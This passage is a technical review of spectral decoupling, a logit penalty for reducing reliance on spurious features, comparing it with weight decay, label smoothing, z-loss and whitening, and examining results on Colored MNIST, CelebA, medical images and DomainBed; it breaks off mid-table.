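The penalty on an example depends only on its total logit, not on which features produce it, so the penalty does not favour new features in general. A shortcut that is equally strong in every training example and always right can bring every example's logit to the target by itself. In the chess book with red arrows, for example, if all the arrows look alike, a network that uses only the arrows already reaches the lowest possible loss, with or without the penalty.

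Nor does the derivation show that the network learns features at a more equal pace, because gradient descent on the weights doesn't follow the path of the α's. In the same linear approximation, it changes the signed logits according to

du/dt = η U S² Uᵀ (α − λu)

where α is the vector of values 1/(1 + e^(uᵢ)). U and S are still there, so the examples influence each other throughout training, and strong features still move first. With strengths of 6 and 2, the response to the weaker feature closes its remaining gap nine times more slowly near the optimum. The cancellation affects where training ends, and a network that stops early may not get there.

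Beck and colleagues observed such a delay in the setting with one noiseless coordinate and 0.7 inputs per example. A weakly penalised classifier first overfitted and reached perfect test accuracy only much later. The delay grew without limit as the penalty approached zero.

### Separate targets for each class

For the CelebA hair-colour task, Pezeshki and colleagues used a variant with the penalty (λ/2)(ŷᵢ − γ)², which pulls the logit towards γ instead of zero. Each class has its own λ and γ, so a binary task has four hyper-parameters. The examples remain decoupled because each signed logit at the optimum is αᵢ/λ + yᵢγ, where λ and γ are the values for that example's class.

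The tuned values were λ = 0.088 and γ = 0.44 for the common class, and λ = 0.012 and γ = 2.5 for the rarer one, which had about 15% of the examples. Taken literally, with a single logit that is positive for the rarer class, these values give the common class a logit of −1.55 (confidence 0.82) and the rarer class a logit of 4.00 (confidence 0.98). The penalty pulls the common class's logit towards 0.44, which is on the wrong side of zero for that class.

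An input halfway between the two clusters has a logit of about 1.2, so the network assigns it to the rarer class. This variant can therefore compensate for class imbalance as well as prevent gradient starvation, so a good result doesn't show which effect was responsible.

It also takes more tuning. Pohjonen and colleagues searched six values of λ and four of γ. That gives six settings for the simple penalty, but 576 if every combination is tried for two classes.

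### Other ways to restrain logits

Several common techniques also limit logits or confidence. The table gives the optimum under each one for a model that can fit every training example freely, where p is the probability of the true class and K is the number of classes.

| Method | What it penalises | Where the optimum lies |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy alone | Nothing extra | At infinity |
| Spectral decoupling | Squared logits | At one finite signed logit, where 1/(1 + e^u) = λu |
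| Weight decay | Squared weights | At finite logits that differ between examples |
| Squared error | Squared distance from a chosen target | At the target |
| Label smoothing (strength ε) | True-class logit minus the mean logit | Where p = 1 − ε + ε/K |
| Confidence penalty (strength β) | Low entropy of the probabilities | With two classes, where p × u = 1/β |
| Temperature scaling | Nothing during training | At the T with the lowest loss on held-out data |
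| z-loss | Squared log of the summed exponentials | At a log-sum of 0, with p still heading for 1 |

**Weight decay** affects all the examples together, because they share the same weights. An example with a lot of a strong feature can get a large logit from small weights. In Puli and colleagues' linear task, a very small amount of weight decay raised test accuracy to about 50%, but larger amounts made it worse. This is because a tight limit on the weights favours the larger feature, which in that task is the shortcut.

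**Squared error** is the loss most similar to spectral decoupling, since it too brings every freely fitted example to one value. *Gradient Starvation* argues against squared error because someone has to choose the target, and not all cats have the same amount of "catty features". Spectral decoupling also sets a common target, through λ, so the objection applies to both when the model can fit everything. When it can't, the shape of the loss matters, and spectral decoupling does much less to reduce the large logit of an unusually obvious cat. With λ = 0.01, the pull on an example at a signed logit of 10 back towards 3.36 is only 0.1, compared with 6.64 for half the squared distance from 3.36.

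**Label smoothing** trains on softened labels, with 1 − ε + ε/K for the true class and ε/K for each of the others. With ε = 0.1, the optimal confidence is 0.95 for two classes and 0.90 for a thousand. *MaxSup* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that the label-smoothing loss equals ordinary cross-entropy plus ε times the gap between the true class's logit and the mean logit. The extra term always pushes the true class's logit down, even when the network gets the example wrong. When a binary classifier makes a mistake, the logit penalty instead pulls the signed logit up towards zero.

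Zhou and colleagues found that label smoothing raised the ImageNet accuracy of a small vision transformer from 74.2% to 75.9%. The part of the label-smoothing term that acts on mistakes lowered accuracy to 73.6% when used alone. Penalising the largest logit instead of the true class's logit gave 76.1%.

**The confidence penalty**, which Beck and colleagues credit to Pereyra and colleagues (2017), subtracts β times the entropy of the predicted probabilities from the loss. With two classes and β = 0.5, the optimum is a signed logit of 2.22 and a confidence of 0.90. Spectral decoupling with λ = 0.044 has the same optimum but pulls overshooting logits back much more strongly. At a signed logit of 10, the pull is about 0.44 under spectral decoupling and 0.0002 under the confidence penalty, because the entropy hardly changes once the probability is close to 1. For the same reason, the confidence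 penalty is not a convex function of the logit, so Beck and colleagues' proofs don't cover it.

**Temperature scaling** happens after training, so it can't change which features the network has learned. It leaves the relative sizes of the logits alone, while the logit penalty pushes the training examples towards equal ones. The logit penalty also involves no check against held-out labels. (LogitNorm, which rescales logits to a fixed length during training, is different again.)

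**The z-loss** adds λ(log Z)² to cross-entropy, where Z is the sum of the exponentials of all the logits, the denominator in softmax. It looks most like spectral decoupling because people describe it as a penalty on large logits, but it has a different effect. In *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026) give 10⁻⁴ as the usual coefficient, list several recent language models that use the z-loss, and credit it to the team behind Google's PaLM language model. However, Kim (2026), in *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers*, traces it back to the Mesh TensorFlow library of 2018.

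Its purpose is numerical stability. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) explains that very large output logits can cause sudden jumps in the loss or a slow divergence. Rounding errors are part of the reason. Stollenwerk and colleagues repeat an example with one logit of 128.5 and ten of 128. The largest logit has a probability of 0.142, which drops to 0.091 if low-precision arithmetic rounds 128.5 to 128.

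Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities and the cross-entropy unchanged but, as Kim points out, changes the z-loss. For example, the logits (2, 1, −1) have a log Z of 2.35. Subtracting 2.35 from each gives (−0.35, −1.35, −3.35) and brings the z-loss to zero. The confidence is still 0.705, but the squared logit norm has risen from 6 to about 13. The model can then raise its confidence towards 1 while keeping the z-loss at zero, by letting the true class's logit approach 0 while the others fall without limit. Spectral decoupling would penalise the logits at every step of this change.

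## What the penalty does to the weights

For a linear classifier, a penalty on the logits is also a penalty on the weights. The logit of an input x is w·x, where x lists the input's features and w holds one weight for each. Squaring the logit and averaging over the training examples gives wᵀΣw, where Σ is the average of xxᵀ. If every feature has mean zero, Σ is the covariance matrix, with variances on the diagonal and covariances elsewhere. So SD adds (λ/2)wᵀΣw to the average cross-entropy, whereas weight decay adds (λ/2)wᵀw.

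A neural network's features rarely have mean zero, but this matters little if the classifier has an intercept, which can absorb the means. The penalty then becomes wᵀΣw plus the square of the average logit.

### Spectral decoupling as whitening

Whitening is a linear change of coordinates that leaves the features uncorrelated, each with a variance of 1. To whiten centred data, find the perpendicular directions along which the data are uncorrelated (the eigenvectors of Σ) and divide the coordinate along each one by its standard deviation. Let eₖ be the variance along direction k, and let vₖ be the classifier's weight on the whitened coordinate. The classifier produces the same logits in either set of coordinates, but the penalties look different:

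| Penalty | Original coordinates | Whitened coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | wᵀw | sum of vₖ²/eₖ |
| Spectral decoupling | wᵀΣw | sum of vₖ² |

The lower right entry is ordinary weight decay. SD on centred data is therefore the same as logistic regression with weight decay on whitened data, as Holstege and colleagues show in an appendix. This holds only when the penalty pulls logits towards zero, so it doesn't cover the CelebA variant that pulls them towards γ.

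For example, suppose a core feature is +1 or −1 and a spurious feature is +5 or −5. To contribute 1 to the logit, the core feature needs a weight of 1 and the spurious feature a weight of 0.2. The squared weights are 1 and 0.04, so under weight decay the penalty for using the spurious feature is 1/25 of the penalty for using the core feature. Under SD, the penalty is 1 whichever feature makes the contribution.

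*Gradient Starvation* describes the penalty as suppressing stronger directions more than weaker ones. That is true for a given weight, but for a given contribution to the logit, the penalty is the same. Weight decay penalizes large features less than small ones for the same contribution, and SD only removes that advantage.

The off-diagonal entries of Σ matter when features overlap. Suppose both features are back at unit scale and agree on 90% of examples, so their correlation is 0.8. A classifier could take its whole logit from the core feature or half from each. Splitting it lowers the weight decay penalty from 1 to 0.5, but lowers the SD penalty only from 1 to 0.9, because the logit has size 1 on the 90% of examples where the features agree and is 0 on the rest. Weight decay thus encourages a classifier to spread its weight over correlated features, even when they are equally large, and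 SD does so much less.

Standardisation scales each feature to unit variance separately, so it leaves these correlations in place. Its effect also depends on the starting coordinates. SD's doesn't, because the same logits are achievable after any invertible linear change of the features, and the best classifier therefore makes the same predictions.

Holstege and colleagues present whitening as a way to get the benefit of SD without its additional hyper-parameter. This is fair for the max-margin classifier, which has no penalty strength to set. After whitening, that classifier minimises the average squared logit while keeping every signed logit at 1 or more. In the equivalence with SD, however, λ reappears as the weight decay strength, which someone still has to choose. Holstege and colleagues searched 24 values in their benchmark tests.

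### The direction under a strong penalty

A strong penalty keeps the logits small, and for a small signed logit m the loss log(1 + e^(−m)) is close to log 2 − m/2 + m²/8. Write E[yx] for the average of label times features, which measures how well each feature lines up with the label. The training objective is then approximately

log 2 − ½ w·E[yx] + ½(λ + ¼) wᵀΣw

and setting its derivative to zero gives

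w = Σ⁻¹E[yx] / (2λ + ½)

With a single feature equal to the label, this formula gives 0.40 at λ = 1, the same as the exact optimum to two decimals. At λ = 0.1 it gives 1.43 instead of 1.63, and at λ = 0.01 it gives 1.92 instead of 3.36.

The penalty strength affects only the length of this vector. Its direction, Σ⁻¹E[yx], is the same as in a least-squares regression that predicts the labels +1 and −1 from the features. With balanced classes, it is also the direction of Fisher's linear discriminant, which separates the class averages as far as possible relative to the spread within classes. A strong penalty on the weights would instead give the direction E[yx], without the Σ⁻¹ that corrects for the features' scales and correlations.

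SD reaches Fisher's direction on Gaussian data even without a strong penalty, by the theorem of Beck and colleagues described earlier. The proof assumes that the inputs, each multiplied by its label, are Gaussian, so the signed logits are too. For a given mean, more spread in the signed logits raises the average of any convex loss, so the best direction has the smallest ratio of spread to mean.

The other sufficient condition is a quadratic loss on each example, with fewer input dimensions than training examples. Cross-entropy plus the penalty is approximately quadratic near its minimum, so the result should hold approximately when the logits cluster tightly. Beck and colleagues tested this on data with heavy-tailed noise. The direction changed abruptly when they introduced a penalty, then changed little as they strengthened it, especially when the noise was closer to Gaussian.

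They also prove that, with fewer dimensions than examples, the penalised classifier's accuracy doesn't depend on the scale of the noise in directions perpendicular to the signal. If that noise doubles, the weights on it halve and every logit stays the same. The unpenalised classifier's accuracy does depend on that scale. When Beck and colleagues enlarged the perpendicular part of a ResNet-18's features, the unpenalised classifier's accuracy dropped substantially, while the penalised classifier held up better. But they also found that the unpenalised classifier can be more accurate when the noise is small, because its preference for large features then favours the signal.

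### Two worked cases

With the formula Σ⁻¹E[yx], we can calculate how much a strongly penalised classifier relies on a spurious feature. In this example, the labels are balanced and an attribute agrees with the label on 90% of training examples, a correlation of 0.8. The core feature is the label plus Gaussian noise, and the spurious feature is the attribute plus Gaussian noise. Both features are at unit scale, though their scale doesn't affect SD.

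In the first case, both noise variances are 0.01. Then

Σ = [1.01, 0.8; 0.8, 1.01] and E[yx] = (1, 0.8)

The determinant of Σ is 0.3801. The core weight is (1.01 − 0.64)/0.3801 = 0.973, and the spurious weight is (0.808 − 0.8)/0.3801 = 0.021. The classifier relies almost entirely on the core feature and is right on nearly every input, whether or not the attribute agrees with the label. With no noise, the weights would be exactly 1 and 0. The high accuracy matches the results on the linear shortcut task of Puli and colleagues, where SD and similar losses reached 100% test accuracy within 5,000 passes through the training data.

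In the second case, the core feature is noisier, with a variance of 1, and nothing else changes. The upper left entry of Σ becomes 2 and its determinant becomes 1.38. The core weight is 0.37/1.38 = 0.268, and the spurious weight is 0.8/1.38 = 0.580. The classifier now relies mainly on the attribute. It is right on 99.9% of examples where the attribute agrees with the label but on only 13% of the others. A classifier that used only the core feature would be right on 84% of each group.

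The next table compares SD with other ways of training on the same data. Each entry is the spurious feature's share of the logit when the core feature and the attribute are both +1 and there is no noise.

| Training | Low core noise | High core noise |
|---|---|---|
| Strong weight decay, spurious feature enlarged five times | 95% | 95% |
| Strong weight decay, standardised features | 44% | 61% |
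| Strong SD, any scaling | 2% | 68% |
| No penalty, unlimited data | 1% | 52% |

SD is far better than weight decay in the first column. In the second, it relies on the spurious feature more than weight decay on standardised features does, and more than training with no penalty. With unlimited data and no penalty, logistic regression would give the core feature a weight of about 2 and the spurious one about 2.2. Those weights match the evidence each feature provides, since 90% agreement provides evidence of log 9, or 2.2. Fisher's formula overstates the evidence from a two-valued attribute because it uses only means and variances. The unpenalised classifier would be right on 46% of the examples where the attribute misleads, compared with 13% under strong SD.

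So SD removes the classifier's preference for large features but keeps its preference for predictive ones. It helps if the classifier relies on the spurious feature because that feature is large, but it can't be expected to help if the spurious feature predicts the training labels better than the core feature does.

Colored MNIST is of the second kind. Digit shape agrees with the label on 75% of training images, and colour agrees on about 85% of the two training sets combined. In a linear model with shape and colour each coded as +1 or −1, strong SD gives them weights in the ratio 0.29 to 0.60. Colour gets the larger weight at every penalty strength, because swapping the two weights leaves the penalty unchanged and the loss is lower when the more accurate feature has the larger weight. The model's prediction would therefore match the colour on every image, and its test accuracy would be 10%.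 If a real network does better with SD, the reason must be something this model leaves out.

### More weights than examples

All of these results assume that the training logits determine the weights. If a model has more weights than training examples, many weight vectors produce the same training logits. The penalty is the same for all of them, even though they may produce different logits on new inputs.

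In a simple case, two features always have the same sign in training. Suppose the core feature is +1 or −1, the spurious feature is five times as large, and λ is 0.01. The loss is lowest when the signed logit is 3.36, so any weights with w_core + 5w_spurious = 3.36 are equally good. Gradient descent from zero changes the weights in the ratio 1 to 5 at every step. It ends with 0.13 of the logit coming from the core feature and 3.23 from the spurious one, a spurious share of 96%. The Adam optimiser rescales the gradient for each weight, so it would move both weights equally and end with a spurious share of 83%. In this example, the share depends on the optimiser and is the same for every λ.

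Beck and colleagues' guarantee for data with one noiseless coordinate ends at the same point, when dimensions outnumber examples, because combinations of noise can then also give every example the same signed logit. Ordinary training fails earlier, once there are more than half as many dimensions as examples, because a linear classifier can then typically separate the training data whatever the labels are.

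Between the two limits, a weak penalty leads to the delay described earlier. This is an example of grokking, in which a model generalises long after it has fitted the training data. The weights first move towards one of the separating directions that ordinary training would find. The small penalty only later pulls the logits together and moves the weights onto the true signal.

Having more weights than examples need not lead to a bad classifier, as Theorem 1 of Holstege and colleagues demonstrates. It concerns the first of the two cases above, with the spurious feature enlarged by a factor γ and many coordinates of pure Gaussian noise added. The noise has a fixed total variance, and the number of noise coordinates q and the number of examples n both grow, with q/n approaching a value ψ above 1. The theorem gives the weights of the max-margin classifier on whitened data, converted back to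 the original coordinates. With σ² for the noise variance of the two informative features, ζ = 1 + σ² and label–attribute correlation ρ, they approach

core: (ζ − ρ²)/(ζ² − ρ²)

spurious: ρσ²/(γ(ζ² − ρ²))

For σ² = 0.01, ρ = 0.8 and γ = 5, these are 0.973 and 0.0042. The spurious feature is five times larger, so its contribution is again 0.021. In the limit, the classifier therefore combines the two features as it would without the noise coordinates.

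The theorem also applies to SD in this setting. The proof shows that the whitened classifier has the smallest weights, in the original coordinates, that give every training example a signed logit of exactly 1. Gradient descent on the SD loss, started from zero, leads to a constant multiple of these weights.

However, the two weights can approach the limit slowly, because the proof's expression for them contains an extra term that acts like weight decay and shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Holstege and colleagues simulated 1,000 examples with about 2,000 noise coordinates and a total noise variance of 400. For those values, the extra term is about 0.2, and the core feature contributes roughly 0.64 and the spurious one roughly 0.28. The core feature dominates, but the extra term still favors large features.

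Noise causes a separate problem when q is close to n. In the limit, the noise coordinates add a variance of τ²/(ψ − 1) to the logits of new inputs, where τ² is about 0.01 for the values above. With twice as many noise coordinates as examples, the standard deviation is 0.1, which is harmless next to a core contribution of 0.97. With only 1% more noise coordinates than examples, the standard deviation is 0.99, and accuracy drops to about 84%. The covariance matrix is then nearly singular, meaning that some directions have almost no variance in the training data, and whitening enlarges these directions until the classifier can use them to fit labels.

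Whitening with the training covariance also performed poorly in the simulations at q = n. Holstege and colleagues therefore replaced that covariance with a shrinkage estimate, which keeps the directions but adjusts the variance along each one. With this estimate, whitening gave nearly perfect accuracy, including on the worst group, when there were fewer noise coordinates than examples. When there were more noise coordinates than examples, it was still much more accurate than ordinary training. Ordinary training got worse with more noise coordinates, which it could use to memorise the exceptions.

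SD has no equivalent of the shrinkage estimate, since it works directly with the training logits. Keeping some weight decay alongside SD can have a similar effect, because it keeps the faintest features at a disadvantage. For example, with SD of strength 0.01 and weight decay of strength 0.0001, weight decay dominates only along directions with a variance below 0.01.

### Networks that learn their features

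The equivalence with whitening is exact for a linear probe, a common setup in which a linear classifier is trained on top of a frozen network. Whitening can change the features of real networks substantially. Holstege and colleagues found very uneven feature variances in all three of their benchmarks, although whitening improved worst-group accuracy only on the two image tasks.

For a whole network, the closest linear model is the NTK approximation, which has far more weights than training examples. There, SD fixes the training logits at ±u*, and gradient descent determines which of the many weight settings that produce those logits is reached. If the network's outputs start at zero and training runs to the end, the result is a constant multiple of what squared error would produce with targets of +1 and −1 and no penalty. Changing λ would then rescale the logits without changing any prediction.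 Real networks behave differently. In the CIFAR experiments of *Gradient Starvation*, which used an ordinary convolutional network, larger values of λ reduced accuracy on unaltered test images. Either such networks stop before they reach the optimum or, more importantly, their features change during training.

If the features can also change, Σ changes with them, and the network can lower wᵀΣw by altering either the weights or the features. The penalty does not equalise the features themselves. If a network doubles a feature and halves the weight on it, the logits and the penalty stay the same. So SD can remove the advantage that larger features have in the last layer, but a network may still form the strong feature first and the weak one badly or not at all.

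A different intervention is to flatten the spectrum of the features directly. In *Mitigating Spurious Features in Contrastive Learning with Spectral Regularization*, Ghanooni, Mustafa and colleagues (2025) add a training term that pushes the eigenvalues of the feature covariance towards equality. They work with contrastive and related methods, which learn features without labels by giving similar representations to altered copies of the same image. They trace failures on underrepresented classes to early reliance on a few dominant directions, and report that the term consistently improves robustness in two such methods, SimCLR and SimSiam. *Spectral Dynamics of Contrastive Learning with Spurious Features*, a related workshop paper by Ghanooni, Wagner and colleagues, adds evidence that spurious features tend to dominate those early directions. These results support the idea that an uneven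 spectrum is harmful while a network is learning its features, but they aren't evidence for SD, which doesn't flatten that spectrum.

Learning features more equally can also reduce accuracy. *To Use or not to Use Muon* tested this by training a convolutional network on handwritten digits, with one pixel added to each training image whose position indicated the label. The Muon optimiser, which learns strong and weak features at more similar speeds than stochastic gradient descent does, began to rely on the pixel earlier. When the pixel was faint, gradient descent reached a higher peak accuracy on digits without it, because gradient descent favours stronger features and the digit was the stronger one. When the pixel was bright, gradient descent favoured the pixel instead, and Muon did better.

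Even an optimiser built this way doesn't always learn features equally. The theory of simultaneous learning assumes exact gradients, computed on all the data at once. According to *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026), noise from small batches can restore sequential learning, with strong features first.

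## Does the penalty reduce reliance on spurious features?

The linear model in the previous section predicts a test accuracy of only 10% for SD on Colored MNIST. A real network does much better. *Gradient Starvation* reports these averages over ten runs:

| Training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 91.1% | 23.7% |
| SD | 70.0% | 68.4% |
| Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) | 70.5% | 67.1% |
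| Risk extrapolation (REx) | 71.5% | 68.7% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

IRM and REx compare the two training sets, in which colour agrees with the label to different degrees. Pezeshki and colleagues merged the sets for SD, so it could not use this difference. The SD network still came within five points of one trained only on grey images.

However, they chose every method's settings using the test environment, and they warn that the experiment therefore only tests how far SD can control which features a network learns. For SD, they chose 450 steps of ordinary training, followed by training with a penalty coefficient of 2 × 10⁻⁵. By the formula 1/(1 + e^u) = λu, a penalty this weak would let signed logits reach 8.7, so the code probably scales the penalty and the loss differently.

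Ordinary overfitting also begins around step 450, so it might be possible to find the right moment without the test set. Choosing the penalty's strength without it would be harder, because a classifier that used only colour would score 85% on held-out images from the training environments, compared with roughly 70% for the SD network. Anyone who selected by that accuracy would therefore reject the better network.

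### What the Colored MNIST network learned

To see which features the networks used, Pezeshki and colleagues tested them on four versions of the test images: grey digits, coloured digits, blank grey images and blank coloured images. On the blank coloured images, colour is the only cue and corresponds to the wrong label about nine times in ten. The ERM and SD networks both scored 9.4%, while the IRM network scored 49.6%, about chance. So the ERM and SD networks had both learned colour, and only the IRM network ignored it. On coloured digits, however, the SD network scored 67.2% and the ERM network 23.9%.

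The difference lies in how strongly colour affected the predictions. On the blank coloured images, the mean entropy of the predictions was 0.00 for ERM and 0.41 for SD. With natural logarithms, entropy is 0 when a prediction is certain and 0.69 when both classes are equally likely. An entropy of 0.41 corresponds to a confidence of about 0.86, or a logit of 1.8. Colour gave the ERM network such large logits that the digit's shape could rarely outweigh them, whereas shape usually outweighed colour in the SD network. The SD network therefore still used colour, but it also used shape.

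It is less clear why the SD network follows shape over colour. Colour agrees with 85% of the training labels, which justifies a logit of log(0.85/0.15), or 1.7, close to the weight the SD network gives it. Shape agrees with 75% of the labels, which justifies a logit of only log 3, or 1.1. A network that weighted both cues correctly for the training data would follow colour whenever the two disagreed. To reach 68.4% accuracy on the test set, the SD network must follow shape in at least 90% of the disagreements (0.9 × 75% + 0.1 × 10% = 68.5%), so it gives shape more weight than the training data justify.

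The training accuracy of 70.0% fits the idea that the penalty reduces reliance on colour, since the network could have reached 85% by using colour alone. The penalised loss alone doesn't explain the outcome, at least in the linear model. The course of training probably matters too, including the switch at step 450. *Gradient Starvation* acknowledges that the mechanism needs more theory.

### CelebA and the balance between classes

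The gain on CelebA's hair-colour task was also large. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and again reported averages over ten runs:

| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 94.61% | 40.35% |
| SD, four-parameter variant | 91.64% | 83.24% |
| Learning from failure | not reported | 81.24% |
| Group DRO | 91.76% | 87.78% |

Learning from failure trains two networks at once. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) gives more weight to groups with a high loss, so it needs a group label for every training image. The SD objective needs no group labels, but Pezeshki and colleagues used them to choose its settings, picking the four values that gave the best worst-group performance. They note that plain SD appeared to do less well on this task.

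As the earlier calculation showed, these values also favour the rarer class, "blond". Any change that makes a network predict "blond" more often will tend to raise accuracy on blond men, the smallest group, even if the network relies on gender as much as before.

A threshold shift could explain the whole gain and still be consistent with the published averages. Suppose the logits in every group follow bell curves of the same width. Raising accuracy on blond men from 40.35% to 83.24% would then require moving the threshold by 1.2 standard deviations. If the ERM network was right about 99.5% of dark-haired people, the same move would lower that figure to about 91% and bring the overall average to about 92%, close to the SD network's 91.64%. The bell curves and the 99.5% are assumptions, so this calculation doesn't show that a threshold shift caused the gain.

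The ERM baseline was also low. Puli and colleagues reached a worst-group accuracy of 72.8% on CelebA with plain ERM by using group labels to tune the learning rate, weight decay and stopping time. That closes 32 points of the 43-point gap between ERM and SD in the original experiment, although the standard deviation over their two runs was 9.4 points. Some other combinations of learning rate and weight decay scored more than 20 points lower.

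Puli and colleagues suggest that a large learning rate and strong weight decay keep the logits from growing, much as a logit penalty does. Their best ERM network had a loss of about 0.4 both on the images where gender predicts hair colour and on those where it is misleading. If they are right, the strong ERM result is partly evidence for restraining logits. Even so, the result means that comparing SD with poorly tuned ERM overstates what SD adds.

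A direct test would compare spectral decoupling with empirical risk minimization on balanced classes. The closest figure I have does not separate class balance from group balance.

In *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) report that ReSample reached a worst-group accuracy of 87.4% on CelebA, against 62.6% for ERM. ReSample uses no logit penalty, but it probably balances groups as well as classes. It raised worst-group accuracy from 30.9% to 72.2% on a version of Colored MNIST whose two classes are already about the same size, which class balancing alone could hardly do.

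Some of SD's gain may still come from weaker reliance on gender. Holstege and colleagues balanced the classes for every method they compared on CelebA, and whitening still improved worst-group accuracy significantly. For a linear classifier, whitening is equivalent to plain SD.

### Shortcuts in medical images

Pohjonen and colleagues tested SD on an artificial shortcut in images of prostate tissue. They took 200,000 training images, half cancerous and half benign, and added 16 small squares to 25% of the benign images but only 2.5% of the cancerous ones, so a network could use the squares as evidence that tissue was benign. In the test set, every cancerous image had squares and no benign image did. They trained control networks on images that all had squares, so the squares couldn't help distinguish cancerous images from benign ones.

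The table gives averages over five networks. The last column follows from the other two if both classes count equally.

| Training | Accuracy | Cancerous images found | Benign images recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 0.752 | 0.523 | 0.981 |
| SD, four-parameter variant | 0.837 | 0.715 | 0.959 |
| Control with weight decay | 0.875 | 0.832 | 0.918 |

Plain SD did not improve performance. The gain of 8.5 points came from the four-parameter variant, with values chosen through an extensive search on the test set. Even small changes to those values reduced accuracy significantly. Pohjonen and colleagues therefore claim only that SD can influence which features a network learns. They also compared maps of the image regions that drove the predictions and found no significant difference between SD and weight decay.

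The tuned values again favour one class, even though the training set was balanced. For a network that can fit every image, the preprint's values give logits of about −1.0 for benign images and 6.0 for cancerous ones, so the network classifies an input halfway between the two as cancerous. This helps on the test set, where the squares make cancer look benign. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, shifting the threshold to detect as many cancers would have lowered accuracy on benign images to about 94%. With SD it was 96%, so SD may have done slightly more than shift the threshold.

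SD failed to prevent reliance on a shortcut created by the way the data were collected. Pohjonen and colleagues trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, first on 9,171 images whose positive and negative cases came from similar sources. They then added 114,227 negative images from one medical centre in Valencia, so a network could classify most negatives by recognising where the image came from. Adding these images lowered the AUROC on a separate collection of X-rays by 0.065 with weight decay and by 0.067 with SD.

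Pohjonen and colleagues report a higher AUROC for weight decay than for SD on both training sets (0.812 against 0.778, and 0.747 against 0.711), but they also state that SD's values were significantly higher. Because of this contradiction, the figures can't settle which method was better overall. The drop between the two sets is almost the same for both methods, so swapping the figures would barely change it. Pohjonen and colleagues conclude that SD did not prevent shortcut learning here, and they advise removing obvious superficial correlations from the training data.

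### New hospitals, image styles and perturbations

SD did better when the test data differed from the training data in more general ways. For prostate cancer detection, Pohjonen and colleagues compared plain SD, with λ = 0.01 chosen on validation data, with a weight decay of 0.0001. All the training slides came from Helsinki University Hospital. SD improved accuracy by 0.35, 1.0 and 3.6 percentage points on three test sets from the same hospital, and by 9.5 points on images from Radboud University Medical Center.

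Much of the 9.5-point gain seems to involve the colour of the tissue stains, which varies between laboratories. When the researchers adjusted the Radboud images to match the Helsinki stains, the accuracy of the weight-decay networks rose by 7.5 points. The SD networks were still more accurate than the weight-decay networks were on the adjusted images.

Artificial changes to the Helsinki images gave mixed results:

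- **Blurring:** SD was up to 12.4 points more accurate.
- **Weaker eosin, a pink stain:** the advantage ranged from 1.2 to 8.5 points.
- **Sharpening:** SD added 4.6 points at the most severe level. Training on randomly altered images, including sharpened ones, had already added almost 40.
- **Weaker haematoxylin, which stains cell nuclei:** all the networks deteriorated similarly.

These are useful gains in robustness, but they don't show that SD stopped the networks from using a particular shortcut. The same is true of the CIFAR experiments in *Gradient Starvation*, which used small perturbations designed to cause errors. On perturbed images, SD raised accuracy from 30.1% to 67.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 14.3% to 24.9% on CIFAR-100, without reducing accuracy on unaltered images. Pezeshki and colleagues tuned λ using the average of the accuracies on unaltered and perturbed images. A stronger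 attack might cause errors that theirs didn't.

DomainBed provides a broader test by researchers who did not develop SD. It is a benchmark suite in which a network trains on several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches, and is then tested on one it has not seen. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) includes SD among the methods it compares:

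| Dataset | ERM, ResNet-18 | SD, ResNet-18 | ERM, ResNet-50 | SD, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 79.8% | 81.9% | 83.1% | 84.4% |
| VLCS | 75.8% | 75.5% | 77.7% | 77.6% |
| OfficeHome | 60.6% | 62.9% | 65.8% | 68.9% |
| TerraIncognita | 38.8% | 42.0% | 46.5% | 46.4% |
| DomainNet | 35.3% | 36.3% | 40.8% | 42.0% |
| Average | 58.1% | 59.7% | 62.8% | 63.9% |

For the ResNet-18 results, the researchers tried 20 random settings for each held-out domain and chose among them using validation data from the training domains, so they needed no labels from that domain. SD came second of 22 methods, just behind the paper's own method at 59.8%. IRM, which had done about as well as SD on Colored MNIST, averaged 56.6%, below ERM. The ResNet-50 figures come from an earlier paper.

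The average gain is modest, at 1.6 points for the smaller network and 1.1 for the larger one. TerraIncognita is the dataset most like the cows-on-grass example, because it consists of photographs of wild animals taken by cameras at four locations. There, SD gained 3.2 points with the smaller network and nothing with the larger one. SD did not help either network on VLCS.

*Invariance Principle Meets Vicinal Risk Minimization* (2024) breaks down the PACS results by domain. SD raised accuracy on paintings from 78.0% to 83.2%, but added only 0.5 to 1.5 points on cartoons, photographs and sketches. The averages for ERM and SD are identical to the ResNet-18 averages above, so these are probably the same runs rather than independent confirmation.

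### Choosing settings without group labels

SD can still help when nobody has labelled the groups, but the gain is less certain. The most direct evidence comes from Puli and colleagues, who compared SD with three other losses that discourage very large signed logits. Marg-log adds λ log(1 + z²) to the loss, where z is the logit, and this term grows much more slowly than a squared penalty. σ-damp shrinks large signed logits before they enter the cross-entropy, so the loss eventually rises as they grow. σ-stitch uses ordinary cross-entropy up to a threshold and its mirror image beyond it.

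They also tested two methods that train an ordinary network to guess the groups, then use its guesses to train a second network. Just Train Twice (JTT) gives more weight to examples guessed to be in the disadvantaged groups. Correct-n-Contrast (CNC) trains the second network to represent examples of the same class similarly across the guessed groups.

The datasets were CelebA, Waterbirds and CivilComments, a collection of online comments in which mentions of demographic groups correlate with the label "toxic". The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, averaged over two runs. "With" means the researchers chose the settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data. "Without" means they chose them by accuracy averaged over the classes, which requires no group labels.

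| Training | CelebA, with | CelebA, without | Waterbirds, with | Waterbirds, without | Civil­Comments, with | Civil­Comments, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.8 | 57.5 | 70.8 | 69.1 | 60.1 | 60.7 |
| SD | 81.4 | 70.3 | 80.5 | 78.7 | 69.9 | 67.8 |
| marg-log | 82.8 | 74.2 | 78.2 | 77.9 | 68.4 | 66.8 |
| σ-damp | 79.4 | 70.8 | 78.6 | 74.8 | 69.6 | 65.6 |
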